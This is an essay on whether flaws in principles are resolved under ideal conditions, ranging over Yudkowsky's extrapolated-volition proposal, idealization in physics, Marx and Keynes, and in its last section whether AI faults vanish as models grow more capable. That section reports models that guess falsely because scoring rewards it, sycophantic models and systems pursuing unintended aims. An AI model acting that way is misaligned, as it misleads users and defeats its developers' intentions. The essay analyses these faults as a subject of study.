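The objection that nobody could hold all the relevant experiences is weaker here, because the AI doesn't have to fit every life into one mind. It can predict what many possible versions of Fred would want and see how far they agree. Yudkowsky accepts that Freds who learned things in different ways would reach different conclusions. The AI should then leave the matter open, and if human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should shut down safely. By contrast, a definition of the good that gave no answer would imply that nothing is good for Fred. But if the answers to most important questions depend on what Fred learns first, the AI will have little to act on. Simulating Fred also raises a new moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed simulation might itself be a person.

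The worry about alien advisers applies almost unchanged to people's distant future selves. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, though it might justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. On this approach, distant selves can warn against a mistake much more easily than they can order something done. However, he had second thoughts before he finished the essay, because a bad starting procedure would be hard to replace if every change needed wide agreement. He decided that these cautious rules might belong in a later arrangement that people chose for themselves.

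Enoch's objection applies less directly here because, as Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson point out in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), the proposal is a way of finding out what to do, not a claim about what makes things good. Yudkowsky denies that the AI's conclusions would have any moral authority. He argues from caution. If members of al-Qaeda were writing a superintelligent AI, he would want them not to build in their own morality, but to consider what they would think if they knew more, and to include everyone else in the extrapolation. They would want the same of him, so he follows the same advice. This is a good reason for programmers not to impose their present opinions, whatever the truth about value. But if the method is an instrument, like Enoch's watch, then its reliability matters, and nobody has an independent way to check it.

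### Agreement, membership and starting points

One person's good can differ from another's, but a single AI acting for everybody needs their wishes to agree. Yudkowsky expects knowledge to remove disagreements that rest on factual mistakes. He also suggests that hatreds cancel out because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other. But people who love everyone can disagree about what is good for others. A missionary and a doctor may each sincerely believe that the other is harming the villagers. Some agreement may even depend on ignorance and disappear once people think about the question.

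Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but suppose we add up the strengths of 100 people's preferences, where 60 favour a policy with a strength of 1 each and 10 oppose it with a strength of 8 each. The opponents win by 80 to 60, but they would lose by 60 to 50 if their strength were only 5. The result therefore depends on how strong one person's wishes are compared with another's, and the essay provides no scale for measuring this.

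If the first extrapolation produces no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few other definitions of what people want, for example by looking further into their imagined future. Someone could cheat by trying definitions until they got the answer they wanted, so he allows only a small search, and only for a definition that produces agreement. This guards against favouritism, but agreement reached after several attempts may result more from the choice of definition than from what people want.

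The programmers also have to decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky would begin with all living humans and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees. Infants raise a different problem, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and extrapolating its wishes alone might lead to some strange mind that never grew up. Yudkowsky relies on adults' wishes to prevent this, and admits that a future civilisation might think him wrong.

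In the most troubling case, only 20% of people would turn out to care about kindness. The other 80% might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious beings, or vote to leave the 20% out. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to prevent it in advance by writing in a list of rights. He thinks programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and would probably get some of the rights wrong. The extrapolation therefore depends on whether better knowledge would make people kinder, which he leaves open.

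The extrapolation also needs a starting account of wisdom, because an AI cannot work out what people would want if they were wiser without one. One teacher might send Fred to study science and another might send him to a seminary, each expecting him to return wiser. Yudkowsky proposes starting from Fred's own judgement, asking what he would count as wisdom if he knew more, and then repeating the question with the improved Fred. But different starting definitions may lead to different final ones. Yudkowsky is content with any that lead to "a Nice Place to Live", though judging whether a place is nice already requires a standard.

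Yudkowsky prefers to begin with humanity's combined wishes, because the group could later decide to let each individual go their own way. If everyone started with a separate extrapolation, no one could revise the rules for how individuals affect one another. He acknowledges the libertarian objection that the combined procedure may coerce people before it sets them free.

Yudkowsky's final safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. Yudkowsky isn't sure the plan needs one. But the judge would have an ordinary person's blind spots. He notes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including its acceptance of interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might therefore have vetoed moral progress. However, a judge who distrusts her own horror may approve something horrible.

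In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the goal as combining the views that the whole human species might reach on reflection, and denies that this would amount to declaring war on everyone else. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. Programmers would not have to decide how much agreement to require or when a majority may overrule a minority. The AI would be used to track an independent truth, which is the case where Enoch thinks idealizing makes sense. But the plan fails if there is no such truth, and if there is one, it might demand sacrifices that few people would accept. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues avoid extrapolation by having actual people negotiate standards for each system's role, though those people would negotiate with their present mistakes uncorrected.

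Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic about putting his proposal into practice. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he said it would not work for a first attempt at artificial general intelligence because the goal is far too complicated to get right on the first try.

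## How to tell whether a deferred flaw is resolved

Yudkowsky came to doubt that anyone could carry out his proposal, though he still thought its goal was right. Other appeals to ideal conditions fail for different reasons. The company's managers applied a hiring rule suited to a company with a different history, and the pacifist rule lost its advantage as soon as a few people broke it. A critic therefore needs to check for more than one kind of mistake.

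### Seven questions

The following list of questions is new, but the questions themselves come from existing debates in political philosophy, economics and the philosophy of science.

1. Does the missing condition cause the flaw? Everyone in the company that once excluded black workers now complied with its hiring rule, so better compliance could not have helped.
2. Has the defender described the ideal without simply stipulating that the flaw is absent? Rawls named causes of migration that just institutions would remove. He would have explained nothing if he had defined a just world as one that nobody wants to leave.
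3. Can people reach the ideal and keep it? Lending on trust is easy to start but hard to keep up, so it is only partly feasible.
4. Does the flaw shrink steadily on the way? The theorem of second best is a reason to check, because a step towards the ideal can make matters worse.
5. Is the principle acceptable in the meantime, and who bears the cost? Murphy requires acceptable results in both ideal and nonideal conditions. When the library loses books, the readers who suffer most are those who cannot buy their own.
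6. Do rival principles get the same idealization? If every borrower were honest, a library that took deposits would lose no books either.
7. What observation, by what date, would show that the deferral is failing? The library's defender might agree to bring back deposits if losses were still above 1% a month after two years.

The answers should not be added up to get a score, because some bad answers are decisive. If the missing condition does not cause the flaw, or if the defender has merely stipulated the flaw away, the reply fails however attractive the ideal is. A bad answer about the route or the burdens is less damaging, because the defender may be able to find a better route or compensate the people who bear the burdens.

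A deferred flaw can be resolved, reduced, moved elsewhere or assumed away. Suppose the town library loses 2% of its books each month. If the librarian gets to know every borrower, and losses fall to nothing and stay there, the flaw is resolved. If she sends reminders and losses fall to 1%, the flaw is reduced, and about 886 of 1,000 books are left after a year instead of 785. If she lends only to people she already trusts, the books come back, but newcomers and the poor have nothing to read, so the flaw has moved elsewhere. If she says only that ideal borrowers return their books, she has assumed the flaw away.

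It can be hard to tell whether a flaw is gone or has only moved, because the defender usually checks only for the problem the critic complained about. For example, the library's shelves would look the same whether the townspeople were all honest borrowers or half of them had no library card.

### Putting the air back

Physicists also assume things they know to be false, and they have a well-developed way of justifying it. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described it in a 1985 article on what he called Galilean idealization. A scientist simplifies a problem to solve it, then corrects the simplifications one by one. If the predictions improve, the original errors probably came from the simplifications rather than from a basic mistake in the theory.

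Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, uses an example from the philosopher John Norton that can be worked out in full. An object of unit mass falls from rest through a medium with friction *µ*. Its speed after time *t* is

*v* = (*g*/*µ*)(1 − e^(−*µt*))

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In a vacuum there is no friction, and the speed is simply *gt*. When *µ* is small, the vacuum formula overstates the speed by about *gµt*²/2, so halving the friction should roughly halve the error. With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, the speeds after one second are as follows.

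| Friction (*µ*) | Actual speed (m/s) | Speed in a vacuum (m/s) | Error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.08 | 9.8 | 1.72 |
| 0.2 | 8.88 | 9.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 9.33 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 9.56 | 9.8 | 0.24 |

A physicist who blames the air for the error can therefore support her excuse. She can predict how much error a given amount of air causes and test the prediction without producing a perfect vacuum. The library's defender would have similar support if she could show that losses fell by a predictable amount each time the library gave borrowers more reason to feel trusted.

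Norton uses the example to separate two easily confused claims. The formula *gt* describes a real falling object inexactly and an imaginary object in a vacuum exactly. Similarly, "lending on trust loses nothing" is exactly true of an imaginary library, but the town needs to know whether it is at least roughly true of its own library.

McMullin's best-known case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Luo and Chua (2026) explain in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that Bohr treated the nucleus as if it were infinitely heavy and ignored the effects of relativity, though the electron moves fast enough for them to matter. The model still closely predicted a known constant of the hydrogen spectrum. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity. His version accounted for fine details of the spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it gave the same results as Bohr's when the electron moved slowly.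 Physicists thus learned that Bohr's success had not depended on leaving relativity out.

Luo and Chua also cite a test from the philosopher John Earman, under which scientists should not treat an effect as real if it disappears when they correct the idealizations. The pacifist rule fails a moral version of this test, because no actual society is likely to have few enough violent people for it to be the better rule.

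### Why the parts may not come apart

Models of societies are harder to correct in this way than models of falling objects. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue in *Deidealization* that philosophers have been too quick to assume that scientists can undo their idealizations. Drawing mostly on economics, they identify several obstacles. An economist may not know everything her model leaves out. Factors too small to matter individually may matter together. And factors often depend on one another, so adding one changes the effects of those already in the model.

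This kind of dependence is the main difficulty for the library's defender. She cannot predict what a mostly honest town will do by modelling a completely honest one and subtracting the books that dishonest borrowers take, because those losses also change how honest borrowers behave. Suspicion would similarly change how honest taxpayers behave under Rawls's voluntary income tax.

Sometimes an idealization has left out more than it seems to. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an economic man who knows everything about the present and foresees the future perfectly. Knight later remarked that such a man would be like a slot machine, with no need for reasoning or intelligence. As Knuuttila and Morgan point out, an economist who wanted to correct the model would have to add both, which is a much bigger job than taking away some of the man's knowledge. A theory of full compliance may have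 a similar gap. People who have never met a cheat do not have to decide whom to trust or when to forgive, so a description of their society contains little about how to do either.

Corrections may also work only where someone has tested them. Experiments in relieving poverty have succeeded in one place and had disappointing results in another, although both used the same model of behaviour. If lending on trust worked in a village, that would not be strong evidence that it would work in a city.

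Luo and Chua reply that these difficulties count only against the demand for complete realism. Scientists never have a complete description of anything, but they can justify a model for a limited purpose by comparing it with a somewhat more realistic one. Sommerfeld's theory was still idealized, and nobody then knew what was inside a proton. This lower standard seems right for deferred flaws too. The defender of a principle doesn't have to describe every stage between the present and the ideal, but she should be able to describe at least one and say how much smaller the flaw will be at that stage. The philosopher Robert Batterman, whom Knuuttila and Morgan cite, finds something paradoxical in justifying an idealization by the fact that scientists will later remove it. Until they remove some of it, the justification depends entirely on work they haven't done yet.

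Even steady improvement does not prove that a principle is sound. Wheeler, in *Idealization, scientific realism, and the improvement model of confirmation*, argues that the inference from better predictions to a sound underlying theory is deeply flawed. The history of astronomy supports some caution, because astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe could often improve their predictions by adding another circle to a planet's path. Likewise, adding exceptions to a bad rule may reduce complaints without making the rule good.

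### Comparing ideals with ideals

A defender can still make an unfair comparison by imagining her own principle in ideal conditions and its rivals in actual ones. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) used the term "nirvana approach" for the reverse mistake, in which economists find that an actual institution falls short of a perfect standard and conclude that another institution would do better. He preferred to compare institutions that could actually exist.

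Demsetz's main target was a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, who argued that private firms would invest too little in invention and that the government or another non-profit body should therefore pay for it. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account by a Canadian free-market think tank, Demsetz objected that nobody can establish this by examining private firms alone. The chapter compares Arrow to a skating judge who sees one competitor perform imperfectly and gives the prize to the other without watching her skate.

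Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that the untried alternative works better. The "free lunch" fallacy is to call an arrangement inefficient because it lacks something that would cost more than it is worth. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to extract, and nobody thinks this makes mining inefficient. The "people could be different" fallacy is to count ordinary human behaviour as a defect of the institution that deals with it. For example, insured people take less care, so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Demsetz regarded the reduced care as a cost of insurance, like the cost of supervising employees who would otherwise shirk.

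Demsetz's complaint about the third fallacy concerns only how to judge actual institutions, although the fallacy sounds like a description of full compliance. Estlund could accept the complaint and still hold that insured people ought to take more care. It also applies to anyone who praises markets without examining them. Demsetz seems to have recognised this, since he argued that government officials avoid risks as private employees do. His admirers are sometimes less careful. The Fraser Institute calls the absence of certain markets for risk a market success, on the ground that markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. That may be true in a particular case, but someone has to measure the costs to find out.

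Comparing only existing institutions has its own risk: people may overrate them because they may come to prefer what is available. Weinberg describes how people adjust their preferences to what they can get. For example, a man who learns that his poor eyesight disqualifies him from becoming an astronaut may decide that he would rather be a philosopher anyway.

The philosopher Jason Brennan applied the demand for equal treatment to G. A. Cohen's argument for socialism. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), Cohen describes a camping trip on which friends share their equipment and chores, and everyone has a roughly equal chance to enjoy it. If a good angler demanded the best fish for his skill, the others would be annoyed. Cohen says most people prefer to camp on these socialist terms, and asks why they should not want to live on them too. He leaves open whether a whole society could live this way,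 and thinks the greatest obstacle may be that nobody knows how to organise its economy without relying on selfishness.

Brennan's *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014) replies with a parody set in the village from a children's television programme about Mickey Mouse. The villagers own property, run businesses and trade with one another, and they are also generous and help anyone in trouble. If the campers' kindness is evidence for socialism, the villagers' kindness should be evidence for capitalism. Brennan concludes that Cohen compared socialism among good people with capitalism among ordinary ones.

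Both stories are pleasant mainly because the people in them are, so the parody succeeds against anyone who argues that shared property is better because the camping trip is pleasant. Brennan goes further and claims that capitalism would be the better system even among perfectly good people, since they would still want their own projects and places to pursue them. The cartoon alone cannot establish that. A follower of Cohen could answer that Cohen was describing principles of equality and mutual concern, which villagers who trade without greed may already largely satisfy. The two sides would then disagree about what good people would do with their property, but they would at least be comparing two ideals.

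Suppose deposits cut the library's losses from 2% to 0.5% a month. The stock after a year would be:

| Rule | Honest borrowers | Actual borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Lend on trust | 1,000 | 785 |
| Take deposits | 1,000 | 942 |

The defender who compares her 1,000 books with the 942 of a library with deposits is using figures for different borrowers. Her figure assumes honest borrowers, while the other assumes actual ones. With honest borrowers, both rules keep every book, though lending on trust is still better because it lets in readers who cannot afford a deposit. With actual borrowers, lending on trust loses 157 more books a year than taking deposits would. The town may think that keeping poor readers justifies the extra losses, but it should know about those losses when it decides.

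### Marx's two phases

Karl Marx was unusually frank about deferring a flaw. In 1875 the leaders of the German workers' movement drafted a programme that promised workers the whole proceeds of their labour, with equal right for all. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx pointed out that even a communist society would first have to set aside part of its product to replace worn-out machinery, pay for schools and health services, and support people unable to work. It would divide the rest according to work done. Each worker would receive a certificate for the hours she had worked, minus a deduction for these common needs, and could exchange it for goods that had taken that many hours to produce.

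Marx thought this better than capitalism because nobody could live by owning what others need to work. But he acknowledged that a stronger worker would earn more than a weaker one, and that a worker with several children would be poorer than a colleague with none. He called these defects "inevitable in the first phase of communist society". He expected that in a higher phase the rigid division of labour would disappear, people would want work for its own sake, and wealth would be more abundant. Society could then adopt the principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!"

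Marx expects society to replace payment by hours when goods are plentiful, and does not claim that plenty will make it fair. He therefore defers a flaw in communism, and communism's defenders have to show that greater wealth would make the replacement possible.

Suppose 100 workers live alone and another 100 each support three children. After deductions, every worker receives goods worth 40 hours of labour a week, and each person needs 20 hours' worth for a decent life.

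| Rule | Person living alone | Each member of a family |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by hours | 40 | 10 |
| Pay by hours, output doubled | 80 | 20 |
| A quarter of pay shared among the children | 30 | 12.5 |
| Equal shares | 16 | 16 |
| Equal shares, output doubled | 32 | 32 |

Scarcity causes one of the two defects here. There is not enough for everyone to have 20, however society divides it, and doubling output fixes this even under the same rule. But scarcity does not cause the inequality Marx complained of, because a person living alone has four times as much as a member of a family both before and after output doubles. Only a different rule can change this ratio, and society could start changing it at once. Sharing a quarter of everyone's pay among the children would lower it to 2.4. The defects are therefore less inevitable than Marx said. He half acknowledges this when he expects spending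 on schools and health to grow as the new society develops, which would shrink the flaw gradually and not only at the end.

Greater wealth would still make the change of rule easier to accept. If the society divided its present output equally, people living alone would go from having 40 to having 16, no longer enough for a decent life. If it waited until output had doubled, they would have 32.

Equal shares also remove the link between work and pay. Someone has to clean the sewers, but under the new rule she will eat just as well if she stays at home. Marx makes it a condition of the higher phase that labour has become "life's prime want". He gives some reason to expect work to become more attractive, since people would no longer be tied to one narrow task for life. But he doesn't explain why enough people would want to do the particular jobs that a society needs, so he comes close to just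 assuming that the problem will be gone by the later stage.

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that if nature supplied everyone with everything they could want, nobody would need rules of property, just as people normally do not divide up the air. He thought the rules would be equally useless if everyone cared as much about others as about themselves. Marx's higher phase combines elements of both cases. If goods became as plentiful as air, distribution by need would have no flaws, but it would also be unnecessary, because people could take what they wanted. If goods remained somewhat scarce, someone would have to decide whose needs came first, and the principle would need a defence that did not rely on plenty.

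Cohen, who had made his name defending Marx's theory of history, later argued in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that the earth's limited resources rule out the abundance Marx expected. He thought Marx had been too optimistic about material progress because he was too pessimistic about people. If people would always fight over scarce goods, equality had to wait until goods were no longer scarce. Cohen concluded that socialists should make the case for equality under scarcity instead of waiting for abundance. Better technology may stretch resources further than he expected, but some goods, such as houses on a particular beach, will remain scarce.

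Until the higher phase arrives, weaker workers and large families are at a disadvantage. Marx could say that the first phase is acceptable because they would still be better off than under capitalism. Whether they would be is an empirical question, and answering it requires a comparison with capitalist societies that tax the rich to support the poor, as well as with those of 1875. The comparison should also assume abundance under capitalism, because if output is high enough to meet every need, a capitalist state could also meet them. Marx's answer is that the distribution of consumption goods follows from who owns the means of production, so a class of owners would keep the surplus however large it grew. This is a serious argument, but it implies that the obstacle to meeting needs is ownership rather than scarcity.

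Marx gave no date for the higher phase and no way to tell that it was not coming. The Soviet Communist Party did set a date, promising in 1961 that the country would have largely built communism by 1980. It missed that date, and the Soviet state collapsed in 1991 without reaching the higher phase. A follower of Marx may reply that the Soviet Union was never in the first phase as Marx described it. That may be right, but anyone who says so ought to explain which society would count before seeing how that society turns out.

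The results differ by defect. Growth alone would greatly reduce unmet need, and would resolve it if growth went far enough. The change of rule would end inequality between workers, but part of the difficulty would move from the distribution of goods to the supply of labour, where Marx mostly assumes that it will not arise.

### Keynes's hundred years

John Maynard Keynes estimated when the flaw he deferred could be corrected. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher a century later. The struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over, provided there were no important wars and no great growth in population. People could then admit that the love of money is "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". But for at least another hundred years, he wrote, they must go on treating avarice as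 a virtue, because it drives the saving and investment that would make everyone rich.

The argument has a mechanism, since saving adds to capital, and Keynes calculated that capital growing at 2% a year would increase about sevenfold in a century. But scarcity explains only why society tolerates avarice, not why people are avaricious. Keynes distinguished needs that people have regardless of others from the desire to be superior to them, and admitted that this desire may be insatiable because it rises with the general level of wealth. Making everyone richer therefore cannot satisfy it. He also expected some people to go on pursuing wealth blindly, though the rest would no longer have to applaud them.

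Keynes thought the change would come gradually, as larger and larger groups escaped economic necessity, so we can check his forecast against those who escaped first. He did this himself, and his only evidence about life after scarcity counted against the forecast. He judged that most of the rich people of his day who had no ties or duties had "failed disastrously" to live well. He called them an advance guard for everyone else, but said he was sure that others would do better with a little more experience.

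Keynes's essay quotes a scene from Lewis Carroll that parodies the essay's own advice. A professor owes his tailor £2,000 and offers to double the debt if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year. If he keeps agreeing, after ten years he will be owed more than £2 million and will still have been paid nothing. Keynes aimed the joke at people who are always saving for later. It applies equally to a society that puts off judging avarice until it is richer, because at every level of wealth there will be more to gain by waiting.

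Keynes's hundred years end in 2030. His conditions failed early, with a world war in 1939 and a population that has since roughly quadrupled. Incomes in Britain and the United States have still risen to several times their 1930 level, but few people would say that the love of money has lost its prestige there. A defender can point out that Keynes said "at least" a hundred years. A critic should have asked him to remove those words, because they leave the forecast with no date by which it could be shown wrong.

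### Whether a principle that fails is false

Estlund would probably object that most of these questions test whether a principle is fit for use rather than whether it is true. He might say that a principle can be true even if nobody can profitably use it. If people ought to work hard for equal pay, that remains true however long they take to start, even if things get worse on the way and nobody can set a date.

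He is right about the route, the timetable and most of the interim costs. A society that will never contribute according to ability may still have a duty to do so, just as Professor Procrastinate ought to accept and write his review. A principle of justice is not false just because its defender cannot predict when people will follow it. Reachability is a partial exception, since Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that a duty lapses when people are unable, rather than unwilling, to fulfil it.

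But the objection doesn't apply to the questions about cause and stipulation. Suppose a critic says that payment by hours is unjust to parents, and a defender replies that the injustice would vanish if everyone were richer. If the inequality would remain, the reply is false for reasons unrelated to practicality. The demand to idealize rival principles equally can also be about truth. Someone who claims that shared property is better than private property for ideal people is wrong if private property would suit them better, even if neither system will ever exist.

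Marx himself could not have used Estlund's argument. He wrote that right "can never be higher than the economic structure of society", so he could not say that justice already required distribution by need and that people were too selfish to comply. He thought the principle would apply only once conditions made it workable. If those conditions never come, he has no timeless standard with which to defend it. Cohen thought basic principles were independent of the facts, so he could keep the standard and give up only the prediction that the conditions would come.

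Most people who defer a flaw also want their listeners to put up with it for now. The library's defender wants the town to tolerate missing books, and Keynes wanted his readers to tolerate avarice. Each is making what Estlund calls an institutional proposal, or something close to it, and Estlund holds that such a proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. Someone who asks others to tolerate a flaw now for the sake of a better state later has to show that the later state is likely to come, and she can't show this just by establishing that her principle is true.

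## Whether the faults of AI systems disappear as the systems grow more capable

Forecasts about AI often give people a reason to tolerate a flaw for now. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, predicted that language models' false statements would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab, a website about journalism. A forecast like this can mean that developers will work on the fault until they have fixed it. It can also mean that the fault will go away because models are becoming more capable, which leaves the flaw to ideal conditions. Stated exactly, that second claim is:

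A sufficiently capable AI system will not have the fault, even if nobody works on that fault separately.

A system's capability is how well it performs tasks when it tries to. If "capable" also meant honest and obedient, the claim that faults disappear as systems grow more capable would be true by definition, but nobody could use it to predict whether a model that is better at mathematics will also be more honest.

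### Sorting faults by cause

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two mistakes by DeepSeek-V3. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found the one D. DeepSeek-V3 was also asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Although it was unable to count the letters, it could have avoided the second mistake by declining to give a date.

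Faults in AI systems have at least four causes, and a single fault can have more than one:

- Lack of ability: the system tries to do a task and fails, as with the letters.
- Training that rewards the fault: the system gets better marks for the faulty behaviour than for the right one.
- Hostile input: studies of text that people write to trick a model into breaking its rules disagree about whether larger models resist it better, as Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reports.
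- Pursuit of an unintended aim: the system works towards something its developers did not want, perhaps very competently.

When a fault is a lack of some ability, greater capability removes it by definition, provided the system gains that ability. Whether greater capability removes faults with other causes is an empirical question. It might make them worse, because a system that is rewarded for a fault can become better at committing it.

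The evidence is hard to interpret because newer models are usually both more capable than older ones and trained differently, and either change could explain an improvement. Comparing large and small models from the same family separates the two better, although developers do not always train every size in the same way.

### What greater capability has fixed

Many faults that critics once pointed to were failures of ability, and some have disappeared quickly. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a new model in September 2026, reports 98%. Epoch AI, which maintains the set, had corrected many of the problems in the meantime, but the corrections can hardly account for most of the difference.

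OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at about 0.5% when it released the puzzles in March 2026. The foundation gives Astra 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% only on a setup that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Even the lower score is a gain of about 62 percentage points in six months, which shows that these failures were not permanent.

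Some faults got worse as models grew before they got better. Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models do worse, and U-shaped scaling when performance falls and then recovers with size. Canale lists an early finding that the largest models were the least truthful. By 2024 the trend had reversed on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that more capable models generally did better on it.

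Google's Gemini models show a similar reversal in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares the larger Pro models with the smaller Flash models in two generations. Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). Pro's score fell by 0.48 between generations, about twice the 0.23 gap between Pro and Flash in generation 2.5, so a change in training may have mattered more than size.

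*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, supports the claim more clearly. In all five series of models that it compares by size, the larger models had higher average safety scores. But models that developers had trained further on medical texts were less safe and less helpful than general models of similar size, so further training on a subject does not always make a model more capable in it or safer.

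### Why models guess

False statements are a better test of the claim than failed puzzles because ignorance is only one cause of false statements. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is unsure should always guess, since a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. Of the ten widely used language model tests the researchers examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

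Suppose an exam has 100 questions. One model can answer 60 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A more capable model can answer 90 and has the same chance on each of the remaining 10.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with one point off per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Weaker, always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
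| Stronger, declines when unsure | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Stronger, always guesses | 92.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 92.5 | 85 |

Greater capability cuts the guesser's false statements from 30 to 7.5 but doesn't change its habit of guessing. Guessing still raises its result under the usual score, so a developer who selects models by that score will keep choosing the guesser at every level of capability.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring and stating the rule in the question. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 75% sure would then lose an average of 1.5 points by answering (0.75 − 0.25 × 9), so it scores better by declining.

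The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects any particular model. Developers can reward honesty in training even if public tests do not, and some models decline to answer far more often than others. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models that each gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time. Gemma-2-9B gave false descriptions 58.67% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 30%, because Llama declined more questions. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore differ greatly in how often they mislead people.

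Greater capability also cannot remove ignorance completely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model which predicts text well should produce falsehoods "even under ideal conditions", because some facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues explain that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to models before developers train them to be useful assistants. An assistant can learn to say that it does not know, so false statements are not inevitable.

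### Suleyman's forecast and the newest figures

Suleyman gave a date, so people could check his forecast, and it failed even if he is allowed the whole of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported that it made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). That is an improvement, but an error rate of almost one in ten does not fit "largely eliminated". In November 2025 *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that leading models still struggled to state facts reliably. That month the probability of a fix was 8% on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*

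The opposite forecast has not been very accurate either. Writing for the Associated Press, O'Brien (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender as saying that the problem "isn't fixable". She thought it came from using the technology for purposes it did not suit. The figures for 2026 show a large reduction, though the fault is still common.

The best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis runs to test models' factual knowledge without web search. The main score adds one for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It therefore penalises guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The highest score was 33 in April 2026, 44 in early September and 54 in the autumn, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led.

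The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so subtracting a model's score from its accuracy gives the percentage it got wrong. The April rows use Artificial Analysis's ranking from that month, and the last row uses its newest one. All figures are out of 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | At most 56 | At most 23 | At least 21 | 33 |
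| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April, but when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time (37 of 43). Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the autumn, did so 69% of the time (22 of 32). It may have given about as many wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in April, despite giving many more right ones. The table shows that a model can gain a lot of knowledge and still guess when it lacks the answer, but it does not show a trend within one family, because the three models come from different companies.

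In early September, the model least likely to guess was MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 1% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis. In the newest ranking, Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most capable models, has the lowest rate. So a model can avoid guessing whether it is very capable or barely capable, as one would expect if guessing depends mainly on training.

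In *KGHaluBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions and GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67%. A model that declines half of what people ask has partly replaced falsehood with unhelpfulness. Developers can avoid this trade-off only by giving models more knowledge, so here greater capability is a large part of the remedy.

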